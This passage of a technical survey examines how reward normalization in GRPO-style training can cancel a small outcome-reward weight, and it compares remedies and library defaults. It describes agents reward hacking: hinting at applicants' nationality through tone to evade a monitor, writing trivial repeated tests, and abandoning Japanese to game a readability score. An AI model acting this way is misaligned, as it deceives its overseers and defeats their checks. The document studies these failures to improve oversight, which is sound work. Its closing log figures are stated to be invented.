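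The same paper tested the change with scores much like those an overseer might give. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scored each response on a continuous scale. In two of the three comparisons, the researchers multiplied this score by a bonus for differing from the other responses in wording or meaning. Each cell below gives the result with division, then without it.

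| Reward | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine figures improved, and the one decline is well within the margin of error. On mathematics problems, where the reward is exactly right or wrong, removing the division made little difference. This fits the paper's noise model, in which division enlarges scoring errors when the true differences are small. Step approval from a language model is also continuous, noisy and often tightly clustered, so a designer may lose nothing by dropping the division. However, dropping it also changes the overall size of the updates, and the comparison does not separate the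 two effects.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, removing the division left the model unable to learn the required format. Even without the division, Adam may slowly bring the outcome's updates back to full size once approval is flat on nearly all prompts.

### One constant for every group

Tang and colleagues keep a divisor in their driving planner but make it a constant c:

A = (r − mean(r)) / c

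The gap becomes w/c in every group, so the weight and the balance between groups both survive.

They also work out why GRPO neglects safety in this task. The reward drops to zero after a collision. If that happens to a fraction α of the rewards in a group, and the others have mean m and variance v, the variance of the whole group is

(1 − α)·v + α(1 − α)·m²

If m = 0.8, the safe rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the unsafe group has one collision in ten, then the unsafe group's standard deviation is 0.24. GRPO therefore multiplies reward differences in an entirely safe group by a factor about five times as large as in the unsafe group. With a constant divisor, the factor is the same for both groups.

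This variant raised the collision-avoidance score, which GRPO had lowered, and improved driving overall. When other cars responded to the planner, the total score was 82.8 before reinforcement learning, 88.4 after GRPO and 90.0 with the constant. Progress along the route, a secondary goal, improved less. Its score rose from 91.6 to 94.1 with GRPO, but only to 91.9 with the constant. A designer who keeps a small weight small should expect the same kind of loss, because the lightly weighted goal receives less training.

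Tang and colleagues found that performance was stable for values of c between 0.0001 and 0.1, possibly because of Adam's rescaling. GRPO's shift in the balance between groups coincided with more collisions. Because a thousandfold change in scale mattered little, that shift is a better explanation for the collisions than a wrong step size.

The constant c still affects the result when training includes a KL penalty. In the earlier case of two equally approved answers, the answer with the better outcome settled at 61% with w = 0.1 and no division. Dividing by c = 0.1 makes the reward ten times larger relative to the penalty, and the answer settles at 96%, as it did at w = 1. To keep the original balance between reward and penalty, the designer also has to multiply the penalty coefficient β by 1/c.

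### Normalizing each reward separately

Separate normalization gives each reward its own divisor and adds the results:

A = Δa/σa + w·Δo/σo

Here w multiplies rewards measured in standard deviations, so at w = 0.1, an outcome one standard deviation above the group's average counts a tenth as much as approval one standard deviation above average. In a group with varied approval, the outcome's effective weight is w²/(1 + w²), or about 1%. If approval is exactly the same across the group, the approval term is zero divided by zero, which programs treat as zero. With an even split of outcomes, a success then scores w/σo = 0.2 higher than a failure, the same as in any other evenly split group.

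The weight w has to multiply the outcome reward after normalization. MO-GRPO, by Ichihara and colleagues, adds the normalized rewards with equal weights. They prove that multiplying any reward by a positive constant doesn't change how the method ranks actions, and they present this as an advantage because nobody has to tune the scales. But if a designer passes w·o to MO-GRPO as one of the rewards, the weight cancels in every group, even where approval varies, since w·Δo/(w·σo) is just Δo/σo. Ichihara and colleagues suggest applying weights after normalization but leave this to future work. GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, includes it.

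#### The model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of 50 actions. Each of the three rewards was the chosen action's value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. Over five runs, MO-GRPO found a good policy faster than GRPO with or without division, both of which learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all. The experiment shows that separate normalization can keep a very noisy reward from dominating an accurate one. But because all three rewards, as described, favour the same actions, it does not test what happens when a designer distrusts one of them.

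Their translation experiment is closer to that situation. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A separate language model then judged how often each trained model's translations were better than the original model's. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B.

| | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the original model |
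|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words, so under GRPO the model learned to avoid them and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. In one example it answered a translation request with a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened with Chinese. The original model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases, compared with 68.7% after GRPO, 70.7% after GRPO without division and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced the failure rate to about 1% for all three methods, so fixing the reward worked as well as changing the normalizer.

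Removing the division did not prevent this hack because it preserves the designer's weights, and equal weights were a bad choice when readability varied more than accuracy. Separate normalization helped because it shrank the readability reward, which had the larger spread and was also the one open to hacking. When approval is nearly flat, a lightly weighted outcome reward also has the larger spread, so separate normalization shrinks its share of the advantages. With equal weights, the outcome reward would still have half of the influence, so the designer needs the explicit factor w to make its influence small.

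Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed constants. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation on an older set of translations and used those values throughout training. The hack did not appear, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalizing within each group. For step approval, this suggests

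A = Δa/ca + w·Δo/co

with constants ca and co measured in advance. This formula preserves w and does not enlarge small approval differences when a group becomes flat. It requires representative data, however, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that reward statistics differ between datasets, which can make learning unstable.

Giving two conflicting rewards equal influence can also stop a model from learning. In an instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for matching a reference length. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO without division raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 6.24 but lowered the length score, while MO-GRPO left the reward model's score at 5.51. The model trained with MO-GRPO learned almost nothing, though Ichihara and colleagues count this as success because they wanted to protect both scores.

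#### GDPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues developed GDPO because adding rewards before normalizing can hide differences between them. In a group of two responses where one earns no reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO avoids this by normalizing each reward separately before its batch-wide division.

The table compares the two methods at equal weights. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of responses that broke the format rule (for tool calling) or the length rule (for AIME).

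| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% / 95.3% | 30.2% / 23.7% | 32.8% / 19.3% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% / 41.6% | 39.2% / 18.4% | 40.9% / 17.8% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO did better than the other method on both measures in every row. On AIME, however, both methods made the models' answers shorter but less accurate than before training. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, the two methods differed in accuracy by no more than a point for the larger models.

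GDPO's advantage seems to depend on the task. Hu and colleagues compared the same methods on programming, using seven rewards and four sizes of one model. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO differed by less than 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO to image captions. Its rewards resemble step approval more closely, because language models judge each caption's correctness, completeness and style on continuous scales. The paper reports better results than with GRPO and proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two captions with the same total reward, while GDPO can. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the designer intends equal totals to mean equally good captions. Setting w = 0.1 makes one full success count as much as 0.1 points of approval. GRPO keeps that ratio within each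 group, while separate normalization replaces it with a different ratio for each group.

#### When approval is nearly flat

Separate normalization gives approval an extreme weight relative to outcomes when approval hardly varies. Suppose an overseer gives seven actions a score of 0.80 and the eighth a score of 0.81. The standard deviation is 0.0033, so after normalization, approval alone puts the eighth action 3.0 ahead of the others. If outcomes are evenly split between success and failure, a success adds only 0.2. The 0.01 difference in approval therefore counts as much as fifteen successes, up from a tenth of a success in the original formula.

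If the extra 0.01 is random, it mostly adds noise to training. A small systematic preference is worse, because an overseer that rates longer lists of tests 0.01 higher would push the model towards longer lists at full strength. Separate normalization therefore keeps the outcome reward small but amplifies meaningless approval differences instead.

#### GDPO's last step

GDPO has a second problem in the opposite case, when approval is exactly flat. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, analyse a batch of B groups in which only one reward is active, with a positive weight w. If M of the groups contain any reward differences, the weighted advantages have a standard deviation of w·√(M/B) across the batch. Dividing by this gives

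A = √(B/M) · A_GRPO

where A_GRPO is the advantage that GRPO would compute. The weight has disappeared. If approval is exactly flat in every group, the outcome is the only active reward, and GDPO's last step restores it to full strength.

A few groups with approval differences are enough to delay this. If k groups in a batch of 100 prompts have any spread in approval, and outcomes are evenly split, the last divisor is √(k/100 + w²). The table gives the resulting gap between success and failure in a group with no spread in approval. The last column repeats the figures for subtracting group means and dividing the total by the batch-wide standard deviation.

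| Prompts with varied approval, of 100 | GDPO | Batch-wide normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An overseer with a fine scale will almost never score every action in every group identically, so w rarely cancels completely under GDPO. But the approval differences that prevent it from cancelling may be pure noise, which brings back the first problem. A coarse scale avoids the noise but makes identical scores more likely.

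Leaving out the last step solves this second problem, although Liu and colleagues found that some runs then failed to converge. Dividing by a constant instead of the batch's standard deviation would preserve w and still control the overall scale.

### Moving weight away from mastered objectives

Wang, Chen and colleagues observed that an easy reward can keep a large influence after the model has nearly mastered it. Their method measures how close each reward's batch average is to its maximum, as a fraction s between 0 and 1. It then changes GDPO's weights to

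w̃ = w·(1 − s)^γ

where the exponent γ controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of a mastered reward. At γ = 0 the method is GDPO.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers and for brevity. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 47.8% before this training, 42.6% after training with GDPO, and 49.9% with the new weights at γ = 0.75. The new weights produced longer answers than GDPO, averaging 856 tokens instead of 487, but these were still far shorter than the original 2,212. In a separate set of fifteen comparisons with GDPO, accuracy rose in twelve. So the reweighting works as intended when the neglected reward is the one the designer cares about most.

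This method counteracts a deliberately small outcome weight. Approval has little room left to improve once it is high almost everywhere, so the method shifts influence to the outcome. Suppose average approval is 0.95 and the success rate is 0.5. The outcome then has ten times as much room for improvement, and at γ = 0.75 its weight relative to approval rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6. A nominal weight of 0.1 becomes 0.56. At γ = 1 it becomes 1, which cancels the designer's reduction before the last batch-wide step.

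Wang, Chen and colleagues also derive the exponent at which an action's advantage changes sign. An action one standard deviation above average in approval and one below average in outcome starts with a positive advantage, because approval counts ten times as much as outcome. With the averages given earlier, this advantage reaches zero at γ = 1 and is negative for larger γ.

The shift reverses if the outcome reward also approaches its maximum, but a model that gets there by hacking has already learned the hack. An outcome reward that can never reach its maximum, for example because some tests are broken, would receive extra weight indefinitely. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to close the whole gap to the maximum.

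SAW, one of the comparison methods, carries a similar risk. The version tested weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is close to zero for approval scores that are uniformly high, but large for an outcome that succeeds half the time.

### Dividing by correlations

CorrGRPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the total reward in the numerator but changes the divisor. GRPO's variance is a sum of covariances, and CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation. With two rewards that both vary, this gives

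A = (Δa + w·Δo) / √(2 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between approval and outcome in the group. If they are uncorrelated, the divisor is √2, and a success leads an equally approved failure by 0.07 at w = 0.1.

CorrGRPO preserves the small weight w when approval is exactly flat, even though the outcome is then the only source of variation. When a reward has no variance, Hu and colleagues set its row and column in the correlation matrix to zero, which here leaves only the outcome's correlation with itself. That correlation equals 1 whatever the weight, so the divisor is 1, the advantage is w·Δo, and the gap is 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation would instead cancel w, because the standard deviation shrinks with w.

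The weakness appears when approval is nearly the same for every action and negatively correlated with the outcome. Suppose one action out of eight succeeds through a hack, and the overseer gives it 0.79 and the others 0.80. The hack's total reward is still 0.09 higher than the rest. Approval and outcome have a correlation of exactly −1, because the hack is the only action that differs from the others in either one, so 2 + 2ρ is zero. The code that Hu and colleagues print adds a constant of 0.000001 under the square root, which leaves a divisor of 0.001. The hack gets an advantage of about 79, whereas GRPO could never give it more than 2.6. A cap on the gradient norm would limit the damage, but the overseer's slight disapproval has made the push towards the hack far stronger than if the overseer had noticed nothing. A larger constant would remove this danger with little downside.

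CorrGRPO mostly beat GRPO in the experiments. On programming, the average share of solved problems rose from 47.3% to 51.5% for the largest model and by 0.8 to 2.3 points for the others. In tests of agents that must finish a task while resisting malicious instructions, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter one. These main comparisons do not include GRPO without division. Since CorrGRPO's divisor often stays within a narrow range, much of the gain could come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation rather than from the correlations.

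Hu and colleagues also replaced GDPO's last batch-wide step with their divisor. If approval is exactly flat everywhere, this divisor is again 1, so the combination preserves w, while GDPO alone does not. In their programming test, average performance fell only slightly with the replacement, from 48.9% to 48.2%.

### Counting the outcome only for approved actions

A designer can also change the reward itself. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of an easy reward often had little effect, so they made the easy reward conditional on a harder one. A short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

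For the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this condition improved accuracy, the more important goal, but more answers exceeded the length limit. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

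Ye and colleagues use a similar condition in their captioning system. A caption earns its style reward only if its length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. They chose this over a gradual length penalty because the penalty would push the model towards the reference length too early in training.

For step approval, the corresponding rule would be

r = a + w·o if a ≥ t, and r = a otherwise

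where t is a threshold for approval. In the coding example with t = 0.8, the partly wrong tests no longer earn anything for their good outcome, and their reward falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The varied tests stay at 1.06 and the trivial ones at 1.10. If GRPO samples all three, the trivial tests lead the varied ones by 0.20 instead of 0.26, because the lower third reward widens the spread. If it samples only the two approved sets, the lead is still 2.

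The threshold therefore helps against hacks that the overseer partly detects, because it removes their outcome reward altogether and leaves normalization nothing to amplify. It does not help against a hack that the overseer rates as highly as honest work. When every action in a group falls below the threshold, the model learns nothing from the outcome, and if the actions also all get the same approval, it learns nothing from that group at all. This could waste many samples early in training, when the overseer rejects most of what the model produces.

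The rule works better with a normalizer that preserves w, because the threshold then handles visible misbehaviour and the small weight limits how strongly the outcome reward pushes the model towards misbehaviour that isn't visible.

### A floor on the divisor, or no update

Two further remedies follow directly from the formulas, but none of the experiments above tests them. The first keeps GRPO's division but stops the divisor from becoming too small:

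A = (r − mean(r)) / max(s, s₀)

DreamerV3 applies a similar floor to the spread of returns. Here the designer would set s₀ near the standard deviation of rewards in groups where the overseer really distinguishes between actions. With s₀ = 0.25, a success scores 0.40 higher than an equally approved failure in a flat group and 0.39 higher in a group with varied approval.

The floor also restores the balance between groups. In the earlier batch with 80 flat prompts out of 100, the flat prompts contribute an outcome signal of 80 × 0.05/0.25 = 16, and the other 20 contribute an approval signal of 19.6. The ratio of outcome signal to approval signal is therefore 0.8, the same as without division, compared with about 4 under GRPO. Division still limits the influence of groups with very large reward differences. However, the floor is one more number to choose, in the same units as the reward, and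 it has no effect if set too low.

The second remedy is to skip every group whose approval has a standard deviation below some limit. The outcome then affects training only in groups where approval varies enough to compete with it. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' length experiments, which discarded groups with only correct answers and found that the strength of the length penalty mattered at every setting tried. A noisy overseer weakens this protection, because random variation can push a group over the limit when its approval would otherwise barely vary.

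Skipping flat groups also throws away 80% of the samples in the batch above. Those include all the cases in which the outcome could tell a good action from a bad one and the overseer cannot. The designer added the outcome reward to get information from exactly these cases.

### The remedies side by side

The table shows the gap between a success and a failure with equal approval, for w = 0.1 and σo = 0.5. Its three columns correspond to approval standard deviations of 0, 0.01 and 0.25 in every group of the batch, with approval uncorrelated with the outcome. A normalizer that preserves the weight has nearly the same gap in all three columns.

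| Remedy | Exactly flat | Nearly flat | Varied | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.39 | w cancels in flat groups |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Can fail to teach a small reward |
| One constant, c = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Slower learning of secondary goals |
| A constant for each reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Needs representative data in advance |
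| Separate normalization without a batch-wide step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Raises approval noise to full size |
| GDPO | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The same noise, and w cancels if all approval is flat |
| Saturation-aware weights, γ = 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.98 at average approval 0.95 | 0.20 at average approval 0.5 | Shifts weight to the outcome as approval rises |
| CorrGRPO | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Extreme advantages if ρ is close to −1 |
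| GRPO with an approval threshold | 2.00 if all pass | 1.96 if all pass | About 0.4 above the threshold, 0 below | No protection against undetected hacks |
| Floor of 0.25 on the divisor (derived only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | Floor must suit the reward's units |
| Skipping flat groups (derived only) | No update | No update | 0.39 | Discards what the outcome could add |

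## Observations from training setups and software

The weight on the outcome reward cancels when the overseer's approval scores hardly differ among the compared samples and the algorithm rescales the advantages. MONA's experiments give some evidence about how often those scores are that close. The source code and manuals of training libraries show, for the most part, whether algorithms rescale the advantages.

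### Approval scores in MONA's runs

In the loan task, the overseer was a monitor, a fixed language model that rated each summary from 0 to 10 for how much it revealed about the applicant's nationality. Each point carried a penalty of 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues report penalties below 0.002 out of 1 for both the MONA agent and the ordinary one. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the smallest nonzero penalty is 0.1, so an average below 0.002 means that fewer than 2% of summaries received any penalty. With eight summaries per application, at least 84% of the groups would then contain no penalty, and every summary in such a group would get the same approval. The ordinary agent was hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries, so the monitor gave honest summaries and hacks the same score.

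The monitor contributed little in one experiment. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the sign of its reward by mistake, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still avoided mentioning it and still encoded it in the tone, even though mentioning it openly would also have made the loan decision easier. This is most likely because the model almost never mentioned nationality in the samples it learned from. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that it tended to avoid the subject even before training.

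In the loan runs, a decision earned +1 or −1 at full weight, so the runs did not test a small outcome weight. If a designer instead added 0.1 times the decision reward to the monitor's score and trained with GRPO, the weight would cancel in every group where the monitor's scores were equal but the decisions differed. The model would then learn to hint at nationality almost as if the decision had full weight.

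In the coding task, the test-writing reward included a score for validity and correctness and a term for the number of tests. This term was worth 1 point for the requested ten tests, with 0.1 deducted for each test too many or too few. The model met this requirement almost at once, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the term had little impact on training. Although the term could add as much to the reward as a perfect quality score, its effective weight was close to zero because it hardly varied.

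The quality score varies, but its scale keeps the differences small. The rater gives each test 1 point if it is both valid and correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds and 0 otherwise, then averages over all the tests. One incorrect answer among ten valid tests therefore lowers the score by only 0.07. Suppose a designer uses this score as approval, with w = 0.1 and an even split of outcomes. If half of the test sets in a group contain one such mistake, approval has a standard deviation of 0.035, and the outcome still accounts for 67% of the variance. Approval can vary too little to keep the outcome's influence small, even when the overseer catches real mistakes.

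In the actual experiment, the weight of 0.1 was on the test-writing reward, so the ordinary agent lost only 0.007 points for one incorrect test, while the penalty for long code was 0.002 points per character. Returning a list unchanged instead of sorting it made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the penalty by 0.016 points, more than the agent lost for two incorrect tests. The ordinary agent's hack is therefore not evidence that normalization cancelled a weight, since the outcome reward had the larger weight from the start.

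Sample outputs suggest that the hack itself made approval scores vary less. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents still made mistakes in their tests, such as writing "Pandas" where the last letter should have been a capital, so neither got a perfect score. By step 500, the ordinary agent typically repeated a single trivial test ten times. When that test is correct, the rater finds no errors to penalize, so all such answers get the same score.

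Even an ideal overseer can give nearly flat scores. In the grid world, ideal approval is the value of the next position for an agent that behaves as intended. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so a wrong move, which wastes two steps, lowers approval by about 0.02 unless it traps a box. This small difference was enough for MONA to learn the task. But if a designer added a reward of 0.1 for each box in the hole, a second box would offset the approval lost to about five wrong moves, even before any normalization.

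Farquhar and colleagues also set approval to zero everywhere. The agent needed a longer optimization horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. These runs used value iteration, which computes the best action from a table of values and does not normalize anything.

The loan and coding runs used a policy-gradient algorithm with a separate value model and a batch size of 16. Farquhar and colleagues keep the other details proprietary, so it is unknown whether the algorithm normalized advantages, and therefore how the factor of 0.1 affected the MONA agent in the coding task. If the algorithm normalized the two steps together, the agent got weaker updates for writing tests than for writing code. If it normalized each step separately, the factor cancelled out.

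### Defaults in common libraries

*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* contains the PPO implementation from Stable-Baselines3, a library that many researchers use for games and simulated control. By default, it normalizes the advantages in each minibatch of 64 samples using that minibatch's mean and standard deviation. Farquhar and colleagues used this library for their PPO runs in the grid world. They do not state the advantage setting, but unless they changed the default, both the MONA agent and the ordinary agent trained on normalized advantages. The MONA agent still learned the intended behaviour. Its reward had no small outcome term for normalization to amplify.

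In the March 2026 reproduction, Heath added a second normalizer, which rescales rewards by running statistics before PPO computes the advantages. Heath lists this as a deliberate departure from the original. Heath kept the original entropy bonus, whose coefficient of 0.05 does not grow with the advantages.

Three other libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, are designed for language models. All three normalize by default, as the table shows. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents TRL's GRPO implementation as of mid-2026. ByteDance's verl supports both PPO and GRPO. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* covers six algorithms, with PPO as the default.

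| Library and algorithm | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3, PPO | Divides by the minibatch's standard deviation | Set `normalize_advantage` to false |
| Hugging Face TRL, GRPO | Adds the weighted rewards, then divides by the group's standard deviation | Set `scale_rewards` to "batch" or "none", or `multi_objective_aggregation` to "normalize_then_sum" |
| verl, PPO | Divides by one standard deviation for all response tokens in the batch | Write a different advantage function |
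| verl, GRPO | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Set `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | Divides by the standard deviation of the advantages | Add the flag `--algo.advantage.no_std_norm` |
| OpenRLHF, GRPO | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Choose the estimator `dr_grpo` |

A designer who adds an outcome term with a small weight and keeps the defaults therefore gets a normalizer that can cancel that weight. The small constant in the denominator does not prevent this. In verl's GRPO the constant is 0.000001, so if outcomes are evenly split and approval is constant, the weight w would have to fall to about 0.000002 before the constant halved the outcome's strength. The constant in Stable-Baselines3 is a hundred times smaller.

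Turning off division by the standard deviation usually takes one setting. AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, a guide to another training library, lists separate settings for the mean and the standard deviation, and turns GRPO into Dr. GRPO by keeping the group's mean and setting the standard deviation to null. Another option is RLOO, which Hu and colleagues discuss in the REINFORCE++ paper. Its baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. verl's version does not divide by a standard deviation, so with w = 0.1 and groups of eight, a success gets an advantage 0.114 higher than an equally approved failure.

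The manuals recommend some of these alternatives, though for reasons unrelated to small weights. Hugging Face warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation may bias training based on question difficulty, and that without this division the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the rewards. OpenRLHF recommends the version of REINFORCE++ with group means for reasoning tasks because it is "robust to reward scale". That robustness is a drawback for a designer who relies on a small weight to limit the outcome reward, once that is the only reward that still varies.

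#### Penalties of fixed size

A KL penalty can limit the influence of a down-weighted outcome reward in the long run, unless the algorithm rescales the reward relative to the penalty. But by default, Hugging Face's TRL library sets the KL coefficient to zero, because several recent studies found the penalty unnecessary. It also takes only one optimization step per batch, so PPO's clip never takes effect. With these defaults, the main limits on the outcome reward's influence are the length of training and the learning rate.

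OpenRLHF sets the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.01 by default and subtracts the penalty from the reward unless the user asks for a separate loss term. Its main example, which trains a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, uses a separate term with a coefficient of 0.00001. This is 4,000 times smaller than the 0.04 used in GRPO's original training run, and it is too small to restrain an outcome reward even if normalization preserves the reward's reduced weight.

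These programs usually use Adam or AdamW, which can gradually rescale gradients too. OpenRLHF also offers Muon, which standardizes the size of each matrix update and so would not preserve a small reward weight either.

### Where the weight enters the code

A designer can multiply the outcome reward by a weight w inside the reward function or pass w to the library as a separate setting. The two methods give the same result if the library adds the rewards before normalizing, but very different results if it normalizes each reward first.

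TRL has a separate setting for weights, `reward_weights`, which gives every reward a weight of 1 by default. Suppose a reward function returns 0.1 for success and 0 for failure, and the designer switches to "normalize_then_sum" to protect approval from the outcome. Normalization then cancels the 0.1 even in groups where the overseer's scores vary widely, as it would in MO-GRPO. To keep the outcome down-weighted, the function has to return 1 for success, with the 0.1 set in `reward_weights`.

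The same mistake is possible in verl's version of GDPO, where the setting is `gdpo_reward_weights` and the weights are again equal by default. If `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` is set to false, verl's GDPO subtracts each reward's group mean without dividing by its standard deviation, then normalizes the weighted sum over the batch. In that case, w cancels only if approval is flat throughout the batch.

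A custom reward function in OpenRLHF returns a single reward for each sample, so the designer has to combine approval and outcome before the trainer receives them. The trainer cannot then normalize them separately. The function also returns a separate score, which OpenRLHF can use to drop samples outside a chosen range. This filter is on in OpenRLHF's main example. If the score is the pass-or-fail outcome and the filter removes prompts where all responses pass or all fail, it discards groups in which only approval varies. Every remaining group has differences in outcome, including groups in which approval is the same for all responses.

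### Keeping the reward of each step separate

MONA also requires the algorithm to credit each step only with its own reward, which these libraries do not do by default. In OpenRLHF's multi-turn mode, an agent can receive a reward after every turn, but the discount factor γ and the parameter λ both default to 1, so later rewards count in full towards earlier actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. verl's GRPO sums all the rewards in a response and gives every token the same advantage, so if one sample contains several turns, the first turn gets credit for the last turn's approval score.

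Setting γ to 0 does not solve this for PPO in verl, because the library applies γ between tokens, not between turns. The reward for a step usually arrives at its last token, so with γ = 0 the reward would train only that token. The workable approach is to split each episode into single-step episodes before training, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

GRPO then also needs a separate group for each step, with several actions sampled from the same situation. If a group has only one sample, verl uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantage equals the reward. This preserves w but pushes up the probability of every action with a positive reward.

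### Published mixtures of rewards

Liu and colleagues observe that research using several rewards generally sums them and applies GRPO to the total. They mention two exceptions that don't divide by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO and the open-weight language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The next table gives the weights and normalizers in four setups from the experiments described so far. For both MONA tasks, the entries describe the ordinary agent, because the MONA agent's first step did not receive the second step's reward.

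| Setup | Step reward or secondary reward | Outcome or main reward | Normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA coding task | 0.1 × test-writing reward | 1 × (share of tests passed − length penalty) | Proprietary |
| MONA loan task | 1 × monitor penalty, from −1 to 0 | 1 × decision, −1 or +1 | Proprietary |
| Heath's learned approval | Predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of hacking | None | Running reward normalization |
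| Liu and colleagues' tool calling with GRPO | 1 × format, 0 or 1 | 1 × correctness, from −3 to 3 | Group |

None of these four setups gives the outcome a small weight. The MONA coding task is closest in form, but its small weight is on the step. The tool-calling task has a smaller and a larger reward under group normalization, but both judge the same response. A designer who uses the reward a + 0.1·o therefore cannot rely on these setups as precedents and has to measure the effective weight in the run.

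### What a training run should log

The first quantity to log is the standard deviation of each reward component within every group, with the outcome reward o already multiplied by its weight w. One can then count the groups where approval is flat, and a useful threshold for "flat" is a standard deviation below that of w·o. Below that threshold, the outcome accounts for more than half of the combined reward's variance if the two components are uncorrelated.

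TRL's built-in metrics are not enough to detect when w cancels. The library logs the standard deviation of each reward function, but a figure for the whole batch also includes differences between prompts, which group normalization removes. It also logs the share of samples whose group has no variation in total reward. This metric misses the groups in which w cancels, because they have equal approval but mixed outcomes, so their total reward varies. In OpenRLHF, the reward function can return extra values for logging, so a designer can record approval and outcome separately even though the trainer uses only their total.

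The second quantity is the correlation of each component with the final advantage, after every normalization step. One can also measure the outcome's share of the advantages directly by recording the part of each advantage that comes from the outcome, which is w·Δo divided by whatever the algorithm divides by. The product of this part and the full advantage, averaged over all samples and divided by the average squared advantage, is the effective weight for the batch. This calculation splits any covariance equally between approval and outcome.

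With a critic there may be no groups, so the most useful figure is the standard deviation of the advantages before normalization. Its inverse is the amplification factor. Stable-Baselines3 does not log it (the value it records as "std" describes the randomness of the policy's actions), but it does log the explained variance, which is the share of the variance in returns that the critic predicts. For single-step episodes, the critic's learning multiplies the amplification factor by

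1 / √(1 − explained variance)

In the earlier example of a critic that learns to predict approval, the explained variance ends at 0.94, for which the formula gives a fourfold increase. This matches the rise from 4.8 to 19.6. Rising explained variance is normally a good sign, but here it also means the small outcome term is growing in the advantages.

#### An example log

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer trains with GRPO on 100 prompts per step and w = 0.1. Within each group, outcomes are either identical or evenly split, and approval scores are either identical or have a standard deviation of 0.20. Where both vary, they are uncorrelated. The table compares an early step with a later one.

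| Logged quantity | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of approval over the whole batch | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Average standard deviation of approval within groups | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average standard deviation of 0.1 × outcome within groups | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Groups with equal approval | 10% | 80% |
| Groups with equal total reward | 0% | 20% |
| Average correlation of approval with the advantage, where approval varies | 0.98 | 0.98 |
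| Average correlation of outcome with the advantage, where the outcome varies | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Outcome's share of reward variance within groups | 5% | 19% |
| Outcome's share of advantage variance | 14% | 76% |

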